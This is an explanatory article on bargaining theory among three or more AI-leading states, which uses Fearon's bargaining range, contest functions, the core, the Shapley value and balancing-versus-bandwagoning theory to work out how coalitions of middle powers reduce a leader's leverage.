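# Bargaining among three or more AI powers: when coalitions reduce a leader's leverage

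## How does a lead become leverage between two powers?

The bargaining theory of war starts from the fact that war costs both sides lives and money, so some division of what they dispute would leave both better off than fighting. States fight because they fail to agree on such a division. Political scientists use the theory to explain why states sometimes fail to agree, and who gets the larger share when they succeed. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes this as now the textbook approach, and concludes from it that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not how likely war is.

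The same reasoning applies to a state that is ahead in artificial intelligence (AI) and wants something from the others. Call the state with the greatest AI-based power the leader and the state in second place the second follower. The leader's leverage is the share of the disputed stakes that the others would rather concede than fight over. Between two states, that share depends mainly on the leader's chance of winning a war and on what the war would cost each side.

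### The bargaining range

The standard version of the argument comes from the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He illustrates it with two people who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. They can also fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20). Neither should take less than that, and both do better than fighting with any split that gives each more than $30.

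For states, let the stakes be worth 1 in total. They could be a piece of territory or, between AI powers, a bundle of things such as chip exports and the rules that govern advanced systems. If the two states fight, the leader wins everything with probability p, and otherwise the second follower wins everything. Fighting costs the leader c_L and the second follower c_F, whoever wins. A state's war payoff is what it expects from fighting, its chance of winning times the stakes, minus its costs:

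- leader: p − c_L
- second follower: 1 − p − c_F

Now suppose that someone proposes a peaceful split in which the leader gets x and the second follower gets 1 − x. The leader prefers this to war if x is greater than p − c_L. The second follower prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_F, which is the same as saying that x is less than p + c_F. Every split that satisfies both conditions lies in the interval

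p − c_L < x < p + c_F

and this interval is the bargaining range, the set of settlements that every party prefers to war. Its width is c_L + c_F. Since both costs are positive, the range always exists.

If p = 0.7 and war costs each side 0.1, the leader's war payoff is 0.6 and the second follower's is 0.2. The leader will then accept any share above 0.6, and the second follower will let it have any share below 0.8. Where they settle between those limits depends on how they bargain. In Fearon's simplest version, one state makes a final offer and the other must accept it or fight. If neither has private information, the state making the offer asks for the most the other will accept. The leader gets 0.8 if it makes the offer and 0.6 if the second follower does, even though the military balance is the same. The right to make the final offer is therefore worth 0.2, which equals the two sides'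 combined cost of war.

A rise in p moves both ends of the range up together, but a change in one side's cost of war moves only one end. If the second follower's cost, c_F, doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, the top of the range would rise from 0.8 to 0.9. If the leader's cost, c_L, fell to 0.02, the bottom would rise from 0.6 to 0.68 and the top would not change. So in this model, a leader that already makes the final offer gains from being more likely to win or from being able to hurt the other side more, but not from lowering its own cost of war.

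Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the stakes, so the same war has a small c when a state is fighting for its survival and a large c when it is fighting over a minor tariff. Very high costs, as with nuclear weapons, widen the bargaining range and make threats less believable. If war costs each side 0.6, the leader's payoff from war is only 0.1, so it would rather accept a poor settlement than carry out its threat.

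The result requires fairly weak assumptions. There must be some true value of p, even if the two states estimate it differently. The states must not enjoy gambling when they could lose a war (Fearon grants that Hitler may be an exception). The stakes must also divide finely enough to allow a split inside the range, which Fearon thinks states can usually arrange by paying money or linking one issue to another. He also treats each state as a single actor. That leaves out leaders who benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer for it, and he grants that such cases matter a good deal in practice.

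States still fight, sometimes because they disagree about p. Suppose the leader puts its chance of winning at 0.85, the second follower puts it at 0.6, and each side's costs are 0.1 as before. The leader now insists on at least 0.75 and the second follower will concede at most 0.7, so no deal is possible. The range of possible deals disappears whenever the gap between the two estimates exceeds the sum of the two costs. Fearon's historical example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even, and Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria.

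The two sides don't simply share what they know, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or to hide its plans in case it has to use them. AI may make this worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could easily reach different conclusions about who is ahead and by how much.

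Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would currently accept fails because one of them will later be able and willing to break it. This can lead to preventive war, which a state starts to stop an expected loss of relative power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) is about how a United States far ahead in AI might reassure its adversaries enough to avoid such a war.

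### From capability to a chance of winning

So far p has come from nowhere. A contest function is a formula that turns the two sides' capabilities into each side's chance of winning. Economists use such formulas for lobbying and sport as well as for war. Write L for the leader's capability and F for the second follower's. The usual form, which Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, takes from the economist Gordon Tullock, is

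p = L^m / (L^m + F^m)

The leader's odds of winning, p / (1 − p), equal the ratio L / F raised to the power m. The exponent m measures how decisive the contest is, and Hirshleifer calls it the "mass effect parameter". A higher m makes the stronger side more likely to win. Two equal sides have an even chance whatever m is, but as m grows without limit, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches certainty, however small its lead.

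Suppose the leader has a capability of 7 and the second follower has 3, with war costs of 0.1 each. At m = 1, this is the earlier worked case. Other values of m give quite different bargaining ranges for the same capabilities.

| Decisiveness (m) | Leader's chance of winning (p) | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.94 |
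| 3 | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1 |

In the last row, p + c_F is about 1.03, which is more than the total being divided. The second follower's war payoff is below zero, so it would give up everything rather than fight.

A larger L raises p and therefore the whole range. With m at 1 and F at 3, a leader that grows from 7 to 12 raises its chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.8, and the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9. To raise its chance by another 0.1, to 0.9, the leader has to grow much more, from 12 to 27. If m is 2, a capability of 9 is enough for a 0.9 chance. How much leverage a given lead provides therefore depends heavily on m, and nobody has measured m for a conflict between AI powers.

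Hirshleifer had doubts about this formula. With the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent that commits even a tiny force, so mutual disarmament can never last if states also choose how much to arm. His alternative makes p depend on the difference between L and F instead of their ratio, so the weaker side always keeps some chance of winning. He expected the ratio form to fit a clash on an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form to fit wars where forces can hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired. Cyber conflict seems closer to the second kind, but that is a guess.

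The ratio form still has good theoretical support. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sort the known justifications for contest functions into four types and find that the family containing the ratio form follows from all four. For leverage between two states, the choice between the two forms matters less than it might seem, because a larger L means a higher p in both.

### Why people ask this about AI

Some people expect AI to move p far and quickly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a "strategic monopoly", in which one state uses superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) to overturn the nuclear balance and reshape world affairs on its own terms. In the model, p is then near 1 and c_L near 0, so the range shrinks to a point at the top of the scale and the leader takes everything, whoever makes the final offer. The paper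 also describes a lesser advantage, "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure.

The idea has reached practical politics. The AI developer Anthropic argues in *2028* (2026) that democracies need a lead over China to get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. Anthropic has a stake in this argument because it competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls on their access to chips. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump making a similar point, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but they think a race for such a lead would be extremely dangerous.

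In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon himself argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across the board, is unlikely to undo the nuclear revolution. Even very good AI-guided drones would not make it safe to attack a country that can answer with nuclear strikes on the invader's cities. If the invader found a defence against missiles, that country would have many ways to restore the threat. Such a country can therefore resist coercion over its vital interests without AGI of its own. LawAI likewise treats nuclear deterrence, rather than AGI, as the most important element of the race.

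In the model, this is an argument about c_L, the leader's cost of war. Hendrycks and his co-authors can imagine AI that finds hidden submarines and mobile launchers, which would lower that cost. Fearon expects it to stay enormous. If he is right, an AI lead over a nuclear-armed rival could still bring leverage, but only over matters for which neither side would risk losing a city.

The United States leads today and China is second. Anthropic describes China as the only other country with well-resourced AI labs chasing the frontier. The size of the gap is much harder to establish. Brookings, citing Stanford's AI Index, puts US private investment in AI for 2025 at nearly $286 billion, more than 23 times China's reported $12.4 billion, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money. Anthropic puts the best US models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and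 thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if Washington tightens its policies. With m = 1, the investment ratio alone would give the United States a 96% chance of winning a war, but a lead of a few months in models would not imply odds that high. Neither figure is L, which has to cover everything that AI adds to a state's power to fight, and this uncertainty lets two governments disagree about p.

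Middle powers are states too weak to lead but able to help or hinder those that compete. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* lists much of Europe, Japan, India and Canada as advanced economies that are keeping their options open. Forethought, a research group, focuses more on democracies with some influence over AI, and names the United Kingdom, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Brookings thinks no coalition of middle powers could approach American spending. But some middle powers make things the leader needs. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, writing in the volume from Perry World House, notes that American chip designers depend on TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands for most of the world's advanced AI computing power.

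Fearon's bargaining range and the contest function in the form above assume that there are only two parties, L and F. They leave out third states, which could ally against the leader (balancing), ally with it (bandwagoning), stay out, or sell their help to either side. Even plans for turning a lead into a settlement include such states. In a passage that appears in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in 2024 that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority, "the stick", while sharing AI's benefits, "the carrot", with more and more countries in exchange for their support. Fearon's model can't represent the carrot because it has no third states to receive it.

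## How much does the leader lose when the others can combine?

A middle power changes the two-state model in two ways. It can fight for the leader or the second follower, which changes each side's odds of winning a war, and it may want part of the stakes for itself. The effect on the odds is easier to calculate because it requires only the contest function.

### The odds against a coalition

Suppose the leader has a capability of 5, the second follower 3 and the middle power 2, and that allies add their capabilities together. If the middle power joins the second follower, the leader's chance of winning is

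p = L^m / (L^m + (F + M)^m)

If it joins the leader instead, L + M replaces L in the two-state formula and the second follower fights alone. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) uses the same rule to model power struggles among three junta members. Adding capabilities is a simplification, and AI capabilities may not combine so easily.

| Leader's capability | Decisiveness (m) | Against F alone | Against F and M together | With M as an ally, against F |
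|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.997 |

When the middle power joins the second follower, the chance of winning for a leader with a capability of 5 falls by 12.5 percentage points at m = 1 and by 32 points at m = 3. It falls to 50% in both cases because the coalition's combined capability is also 5. The loss is larger at m = 3 only because the leader's chance against the second follower alone was higher, at 82% compared with 62.5% at m = 1.

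The comparison is reversed for a leader with a capability of 20, which loses 7 points because of the same coalition at m = 1 and about 1 point at m = 3.

The reason is easier to see in odds than in probabilities. If the middle power joins the second follower instead of staying out, the leader's odds of winning fall by a factor of ((F + M) / F)^m, however strong the leader is. Here that factor is 1.7 at m = 1 and 4.6 at m = 3. At m = 3, the odds for a leader of strength 5 fall from 4.6:1 to 1:1. The odds for a leader of strength 20 fall by the same factor, from 296:1 to 64:1, but that leader still wins almost every time, so it can demand nearly as much as before.

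A decisive contest therefore makes the coalition matter more when it roughly matches the leader, and almost removes its effect when the leader is far stronger than everyone else. In this example, decisiveness starts to reduce the leader's loss when the leader's capability is a little over 9, nearly twice the coalition's total. A leader of 8 loses 11 points at m = 1 and 15 at m = 3, while a leader of 10 loses about 10 points at m = 1 and 8.5 at m = 3.

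If more middle powers joined a coalition against a leader of 20, raising the coalition's total from 5 to 10, then 15, then 20, the leader's chance of winning at m = 3 would fall from 0.98 to 0.89, 0.70 and 0.50. At m = 1 it would fall more evenly, from 0.80 to 0.67, 0.57 and 0.50. So in a decisive contest, the first middle powers to join against a dominant leader reduce its chance very little, and later ones reduce it much more.

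These results don't depend much on the ratio form. In Hirshleifer's difference form, equally matched sides still have an even chance of winning, and a given middle power still matters less the further the leader is ahead of the coalition.

### Which divisions of the stakes are safe?

The odds alone don't determine how three states would divide the stakes, because each pair has to agree on a split before it can act together. In the extreme case, m is so high that the larger side always wins, and we assume for now that fighting costs nothing. Polborn and Polborn point out that Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's older model of juntas is close to this limit.

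Let the leader have 45% of all capability, the second follower 30% and the middle power 25%. Any two of them can beat the third. Call a division of the stakes safe if no state, and no pair of states, could get more by fighting the rest. Write x_L, x_F and x_M for the three shares. Since any pair can win everything, each pair must already receive at least 1:

- x_L + x_F ≥ 1
- x_L + x_M ≥ 1
- x_F + x_M ≥ 1

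Each share appears in two of these conditions, so adding the conditions together gives 2(x_L + x_F + x_M) ≥ 3. The three shares would have to total at least 1.5, but there is only 1 to divide, so no division is safe. Game theorists call the set of safe divisions the core, which is empty here.

Suppose the leader and the second follower agree to take half each, leaving the middle power with nothing. The middle power then offers the second follower 0.6 of the total and keeps 0.4, which is better for both. The leader now has nothing, so it offers the middle power an even split, which beats 0.4. The second follower is now left out and can make another offer, and the bidding can continue indefinitely.

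The leader's 45% gives it no advantage here. It would be in the same position with 34%, since all that matters is whether any two states can beat the third.

If the leader has 55%, the second follower 25% and the middle power 20%, the leader can beat the other two combined, since together they have only 45%. The only safe division then gives the leader everything. In this limit, a leader that crosses one half goes from having no secure share of the stakes to having all of them.

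But war also causes losses, which make a settlement easier. If any pair that fights in the 45, 30 and 25 case loses C between them, each pair needs only 1 − C to be content. Together, the three conditions require a total of at least 1.5 × (1 − C), which is no more than 1 when C is at least one third. If C is 0.4, every pair must have at least 0.6, so a division is safe as long as nobody, including the leader, holds more than 0.4.

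In a less extreme contest, smaller costs are enough. The table below gives the range of shares the leader could hold safely if the three states had capabilities of 5, 3 and 2 and war cost each participant 0.1. The two-party column is the ordinary bargaining range. The three-party column applies the same test to every state and every pair, and assumes the state outside a pair fights it.

| Decisiveness (m) | Leader and second follower only | With the middle power |
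|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 to 0.73 | 0.40 to 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.72 to 0.92 | 0.51 to 0.70 |

At m = 1, the most the leader can demand hardly changes when the others combine. Its chance of winning is 12.5 points lower against the two others together, but the two opponents also have two sets of war costs to avoid, which nearly offsets the loss. If the allies could fight for a combined cost of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the most the leader could demand would be 0.60. At m = 3, the maximum demand falls by 22 points even when each ally's war cost is 0.1.

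A coalition of this size does not lower the upper limit for a leader of 20. At m = 1, the second follower and the middle power would together have a 0.2 chance of winning and costs of 0.2, so fighting together would be worth nothing to them. The second follower would have a 0.12 chance of winning at a cost of 0.1 if it fought alone against the other two, so it would still hold out for a share of about 0.02. The leader could therefore demand up to 0.98, compared with 0.97 if the second follower were its only opponent.

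### When does a balance last?

Political scientists studied a closely related problem in the 1980s. In their models, states compete for one another's resources, which they also use to fight. A state that gains resources therefore becomes stronger, and its partners have to consider that before helping it.

Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, assume that national leaders want more resources but care first about their country's survival, and that they look ahead to the situations their alliances would create. In their book *The Balance of Power* (1989), Ordeshook, Niou and Rose define two kinds of stability in this model. A system is stable when no state risks losing its sovereignty. Resource stability is stricter because it requires that the distribution of wealth and power change only through differences in economic growth. They conclude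 that both kinds are possible.

If a system has the first kind of stability but not resource stability, every state survives, but a strong state may still be able to take resources from a weaker one by threatening it. A leader could therefore have considerable leverage without conquering anyone. With resource stability, such threats don't work.

In Niou and Ordeshook's later model of 1990, as Polborn and Polborn describe it, resources are stable only if one state holds exactly half of them. The model concerns the stability of resources because coalitions can take part of a victim's resources without eliminating it.

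The reasoning for the leader is roughly this. Suppose the leader holds 50, the middle power 30 and the second follower 20. The two weaker states can't beat the leader, because together they only equal it. The leader could beat the middle power with the second follower's help, but any gain would give the leader more than half, and it could then take everything, including the second follower's share. So the second follower would help only if it, rather than the leader, kept all the gains, and then the leader would have no reason to fight.

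The core gives a different result. A leader with exactly half would still have an even chance of winning everything by fighting the other two, and under the core that chance is worth half the stakes. The core would also allow the leader and the second follower to make a binding deal to divide the middle power's share. States that put survival first and look ahead would refuse some of those gambles and deals.

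In Wagner's (1986) *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, states also look ahead, but they move in sequence and can't make binding agreements. Wagner uses the first kind of stability, which Van Belle (1998), in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, summarises as the continued survival of all participants. Wagner finds that systems of two to five states can be stable even when one state's gain is always another's loss, and that three is the most stable number in one well-defined sense. Each type of system also has at least one distribution of power that produces peace, and the more stable of these peaceful distributions are unequal.

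Wagner explains why a state attacked by two others can survive. Neither attacker can stop the other from taking advantage of the division of the spoils, so each has to watch the other's gains as well as its own. This helps preserve the victim's independence. He suggests that the conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union over how to divide Germany may be an example.

According to a note in the same article, Robert Powell and Emerson Niou had each pointed out to Wagner that a threatened state could give one attacker just enough to bring it up to half of all resources. If three states hold 45, 30 and 25, and the smallest is threatened by the other two, it could give the leader 5, a fifth of its holdings, leaving 50, 30 and 20. The leader would gain 5 without a fight, but only because the smallest state also faced a second attacker.

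Wagner adds that the payment works only if the second follower cannot respond before the transfer is complete. If the second follower can make a counter-offer, it and the middle power will both prefer to join against a leader that tries to take advantage of the offer. So with the same three capabilities, the leader can end up better off or facing a coalition, depending on who can move first.

Horowitz (2001), in *The Balance of Power*, reaches a result less favourable to a leader. He assumes that every threatened country must be able to serve as a crucial partner in a coalition that deters the threat. He shows that every member of a minimum winning coalition, meaning one that would no longer win if any member left, is then guaranteed to lose no resources. With 45, 30 and 25, every pair is a minimum winning coalition, so on this assumption the leader would have no leverage over either of the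 others. Horowitz calls the assumption strong, and the article's subtitle, "Formal Perfection and Practical Flaws", suggests he had doubts about how the theory works in practice.

Polborn and Polborn are more pessimistic about three-way balances. In their model, the losers of a fight lose everything, nobody can make concessions to avoid a fight, and the weaker side always has some chance of winning. They find that stable distributions of power are fairly rare and require substantial differences in power between all three members and a contest that is neither too decisive nor too random. They designed the model for juntas and say that it doesn't directly address wars between states. But it shows that the results from the 1980s depend on what losers can keep and whether threatened states can make concessions.

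### An average over possible coalitions

An empty core means that some coalition can upset any division, but it doesn't give the leader's likely share. Game theorists often estimate that share with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. It assigns each party the average amount it adds to the coalitions it could join.

To apply the Shapley value here, we set each group's worth equal to its chance of beating all the states outside it combined. All three states together are worth 1 because there is nobody left to fight. If the states join a single group one at a time, each state's contribution is the amount by which the group's worth rises when it joins. A state's Shapley value is its average contribution over all six possible orders of joining.

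With capabilities of 5, 3 and 2 and m = 3, the leader's contributions are as follows.

| Order of joining | Group's value before the leader joins | Value afterwards | Leader's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader first (two orders) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second follower, leader, middle power | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Middle power, leader, second follower | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Leader last (two orders) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

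The leader contributes 0.50 in four of the six orders and 0.91 in the other two, so its average contribution is about 0.64. It contributes most when it joins one other state against the third, because it turns an almost certain loss into an almost certain win.

At m = 1, each group's chance of winning equals its share of total capability, so a state always contributes its own share, whatever order it joins in. The leader gets 0.50, the second follower 0.30 and the middle power 0.20.

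| State | Two-party odds, m = 1 | Shapley value, m = 1 | Two-party odds, m = 3 | Shapley value, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Second follower | 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Middle power | none | 0.20 | none | 0.15 |

The leader's share falls by 12.5 percentage points at m = 1 and by about 18.5 at m = 3. For a leader of 20 facing the same two states, the share falls from 0.87 to 0.80 at m = 1 and from 0.997 to 0.99 at m = 3.

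The 45, 30 and 25 case shows how badly a leader with less than half of the total can do. Its Shapley value is 0.45 at m = 1 and 0.53 at m = 3. But when the larger side always wins, the leader's value drops to one third, the same as each follower's, even though it would be certain to beat the second follower alone. A leader in this position would prefer a moderately decisive contest to a perfectly decisive one.

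### A third claimant and a third fighter

The leader loses partly because it has another state to share with, and partly because the middle power might fight beside the second follower. The leader could reduce the second loss by keeping its rivals apart, but the first would remain.

At m = 1, the leader's whole loss comes from sharing the stakes with the middle power, which takes a fifth of them. The leader and the second follower each get a fifth less than they would have had without it, so they still split the rest 5 to 3, as they did when they were alone.

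At m = 3, the middle power's presence raises the second follower's share from 0.18 to 0.21, even though there is now another state to share with. Both this gain and everything the middle power receives come out of the leader's share. Sharing alone couldn't produce this result. The second follower gains because it now has a possible partner.

One way to measure the two causes is to imagine that no state can ally with any other. Polborn and Polborn allow for a three-sided fight in which each participant fights for itself, and the leader's chance of winning is then

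p = L^m / (L^m + F^m + M^m)

With capabilities of 5, 3 and 2, this gives the leader 0.50 at m = 1, which is its Shapley value, and 0.78 at m = 3. So at m = 3 the leader would lose 4 points, from 0.82 to 0.78, if a third claimant arrived and fought only for itself. It loses another 14, from 0.78 to 0.64, when the others can form alliances.

The 14 points are an average that includes the alliances the leader itself could join. If the middle power were certain to join the second follower, the leader's chance would be 0.50. If the middle power were certain to join the leader, the two together would have a chance of 0.93, but the leader would have to share the proceeds. The Shapley value treats every order of joining as equally likely, so it leaves out anything a government might know about which side a country favours. It is a reasonable estimate when the alignments are open, but a poor one when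 history or geography has largely settled them.

It also leaves out the costs of war, and a division based on it may not be safe from attack. At m = 3 the leader and the second follower get 0.85 between them, but together they would have a 0.98 chance of beating the middle power. If war had no costs, they would attack. With war costs of 0.1 each, their joint war payoff is only 0.78, so they do better by accepting the division. No other pair, and no state on its own, would gain by fighting either. The leader's share also lies inside its three-party range of 0.51 to 0.70.

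### When nobody can enforce the deal

The core and the Shapley value belong to cooperative game theory, which assumes that coalition members can make binding deals. If the second follower promises the middle power 40% of whatever they win, the middle power can count on receiving it. But no court could enforce such a promise between states.

In Polborn and Polborn's model, nobody can promise anything beyond the current fight, so allies may turn on each other once they have won. This can make a large difference to the middle power. Suppose the leader has a capability of 5, the second follower 3 and the middle power 2, with m = 3. If the two weaker powers attack the leader together, their chance of winning is 0.5. If they then fight each other, the middle power's chance is 0.23. Its overall chance of ending up with the stakes is therefore only 0.11, compared with 0.39 for the second follower.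 The middle power would be better off with its Shapley value of 0.15, even ignoring the damage from two wars.

At m = 1 the same calculation gives the middle power 0.20, again equal to its Shapley value. The lack of binding deals therefore weakens the coalition in the more decisive contest, where the coalition would otherwise have hurt the leader most. A leader that doubts its rivals could trust each other has good reason to discount the 32-point drop in its odds and ask for more than 0.64.

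The leader can't bind itself either, so its offer to a middle power has the same weakness. Wagner argues that William Riker, in his earlier case against stable balances of power, wrongly assumed that coalition agreements were enforceable. In Wagner's own model, the system may become less stable when states are better able to make binding agreements. Two states that trust each other can safely divide up a third, which might be the leader, the second follower or the middle power. If they lack that trust, each has to consider what its partner would do after the victory, and may decide it is safer if the intended victim survives.

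## When do weaker powers ally against the leader, join it or stay out?

Two states that could combine against a leader might not, because one distrusts the other or for other reasons. Political scientists usually describe the decision as a choice between balancing against the strongest state and bandwagoning with it (joining its side). A state can also wait and take neither side while the others bargain or fight.

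The choice matters a great deal to a leader of moderate strength. In the earlier example with capabilities of 5, 3 and 2 and m = 3, the leader's chance of winning ranges from 50% to 93%, depending on that choice. A leader that expects the middle power's help but faces a coalition instead will have demanded far too much.

*Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) notes that international relations scholars have traditionally believed that states balance against threatening increases in power, while policymakers have usually feared or hoped that states would join the rising power. In 1947 Dean Acheson, a senior American official, warned the cabinet that if Greece came under Russian influence, the effects would spread to Turkey, Italy, France and the rest of Western Europe. Napoleon expected each victory to lead to another, but his countryman Carnot feared that annexing too much would weaken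 France and lead to endless war.

A leader that presses its advantage creates opposition if Carnot and the scholars are right, but each success makes the next one easier if Acheson and Napoleon are right. Walt (1988), in *Testing theories of alliance formation*, points out that an empire built through bandwagoning would also be fragile, since a minor setback could start a wave of defections.

In *Revisiting Responses to Power Preponderance*, Chong objects that scholars have hardly questioned the assumption that states' main options are balancing against the leader and bandwagoning with it. More than a decade after the United States became the only superpower, scholars were still asking why no state had balanced against it. This is less puzzling if states can also wait, because a state that doesn't balance hasn't necessarily joined the leader.

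### Power, threat or profit?

The classic case for balancing comes from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). "Secondary states, if they are free to choose, flock to the weaker side," Waltz writes, because the stronger side is the one that threatens them and the weaker side appreciates them more. But Waltz adds that the coalition must become strong enough to deter an attack. Followers with capabilities of 3 and 2 might manage this against a leader of 5, since together they would have an even chance of winning. Against a leader of 20, their chance would be 1.5% at m = 3, so Waltz's argument would give them little reason to ally.

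Stephen Walt agrees that states usually balance, but thinks they balance against the most threatening state, which may not be the most powerful one. The threat a state poses depends on its power, how close it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive others think it is. Walt argues that threat explains the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan better than power alone does. His theory also fits the later Cold War, when China moved towards the American-led alliance even though that alliance had more than three times the economic output of the Soviet one.

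The contest function can show how power and threat together affect the middle power's choice. Suppose the middle power would keep 90% of what it values if the second follower won a war, and 60% if the leader won. With capabilities of 5, 3 and 2 and m = 3, it can expect to keep 75% by balancing, 65% by waiting and 62% by bandwagoning. If it considered the leader less dangerous than the second follower, and expected to keep 90% if the leader won and 60% if the second follower won, bandwagoning would be best with the same capabilities.

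In this example the threat determines which side the middle power favours, and the balance of power determines how much difference its help makes. Against a leader of 20, balancing would raise the share the middle power can expect to keep by less than half a percentage point, so almost any loss from fighting would make waiting the better choice. A leader of 5, however, could lose a lot by frightening the middle power, and could gain leverage by reassuring it, without any growth in capability.

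Schweller reviews several critics who say that Walt's theory neglects politics inside each state. Robert Kaufman argues that democratic politics delays balancing, and cites the slow Western response to Hitler as evidence. Walt replies that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938, and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. Deborah Larson argues that a weak government may join a powerful state to end foreign subversion, get economic help and undermine its rivals at home. Steven David calls it "omnibalancing" when leaders weigh domestic threats to their survival together with foreign ones.

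Schweller thinks Walt's theory holds up fairly well against these objections, partly because Walt already expects weak states to bandwagon more often. The objections still make a middle power's choice harder to predict. A leader would need to know whom the middle power's government fears, which could be an opposition party or an army faction rather than either of the two AI powers.

Schweller's own criticism is that both sides of the debate wrongly treat balancing and bandwagoning as two ways to get security. States balance to keep what they have, but they usually bandwagon to gain something, so a state may join the stronger side even when that side doesn't threaten it. Schweller compares this with buck-passing, in which a state leaves others to bear the burden of resisting an aggressor. A state that bandwagons for profit leaves others to bear the burden of the aggression, then collects part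 of the spoils.

If Schweller is right, a leader will find it easiest to recruit dissatisfied middle powers, because satisfied ones have more to lose from change and less to gain. Walt found little evidence in his survey of the Middle East that states choose allies to obtain economic or military aid, which counts against a crude version of this argument. But a share in the spoils of victory can be worth much more than aid.

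### When one state attacks another

A chapter of Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) examines what a third state does when one state threatens another. The third state can join the attacker, join the target or wait. Its best choice depends partly on how well allied forces combine. Two armies may be stronger together than the sum of their separate strengths if they attack from different directions and share intelligence, or weaker if they use incompatible equipment and argue over who is in command.

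The earlier calculations assumed that an alliance's capability is the sum of its members' capabilities. This example shows what changes if it is 0.8, 1 or 1.2 times that sum. Suppose the leader (5) attacks the second follower (3). Winning allies divide the stakes in proportion to their individual capabilities. If the middle power (2) waits, the winner absorbs the loser's capability, which brings its own to 8, and the middle power settles with it for 2/10 of the stakes. These simplified rules are for illustration and do not come from Powell's model. The table shows the middle power's expected share of the stakes, before any costs of war.

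| Decisiveness (m) | Value of allied forces | Join the second follower | Join the leader | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 of their sum | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 1 | their sum | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.2 times their sum | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.8 of their sum | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 3 | their sum | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.2 times their sum | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

At m = 1, when allied forces are worth exactly their sum, the three choices are equally good for the middle power. An alliance with the leader has a 70% chance of winning and would give the middle power two sevenths of the stakes if it won. An alliance with the second follower has a 50% chance and would give it two fifths. Its expected share is 0.20 in both cases. If allies lose a fifth of their strength through poor coordination, the middle power should wait. If they gain a fifth by working together, it should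 join a side, and the weaker side is slightly better.

At m = 3 the leader is the best partner in every row, because its higher chance of winning more than makes up for the smaller share. Balancing becomes better than bandwagoning only when allied forces are worth about 1.3 times their sum, so on these terms the middle power would choose a coalition against the leader only if its members cooperated very well.

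The table leaves out the cost of war, which the middle power avoids by waiting. With the cost of 0.1 used in the earlier examples, waiting becomes the best choice in all six rows, and the highest value for joining a side falls from 0.27 to 0.17. A middle power therefore need not be timid to stay out of a war between two larger ones, because the most it could gain by joining, 0.07, is less than the cost of fighting.

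This result depends heavily on assuming that a middle power can keep its 0.20 if it waits. In a contest with m = 3, a state of 2 would have only a 1.5% chance of beating a state of 8, so the winner could demand nearly everything. Waiting is safer if the war exhausts the winner or if the middle power has other protection, such as nuclear weapons. It is dangerous if the winner comes out stronger and turns to the middle power next.

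### What does a stronger partner demand?

The table assumes that allies divide the stakes in proportion to capability. A powerful partner may insist on more than its proportional share, and this can change which side the middle power prefers.

*Multilateral War Bargaining* (Krainin 2014) studies this trade-off in a model with three players. The model is static, meaning that nothing changes over time, and it has complete information, so every player knows the others' strength. Under those conditions the players always avoid war, but the threat of war still determines which alliances form. A stronger ally makes it easier to threaten the player left outside, but it also demands a larger share of what the alliance gets.

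Krainin finds that balancing alliances form when a player's payoff inside an alliance falls steadily as its partner's resources rise, and that bandwagoning alliances form when the payoff rises steadily. A middle power that does worse with a stronger partner will choose the weaker of its two possible partners, the second follower, and so oppose the leader. If it does better with a stronger partner, it will join the leader.

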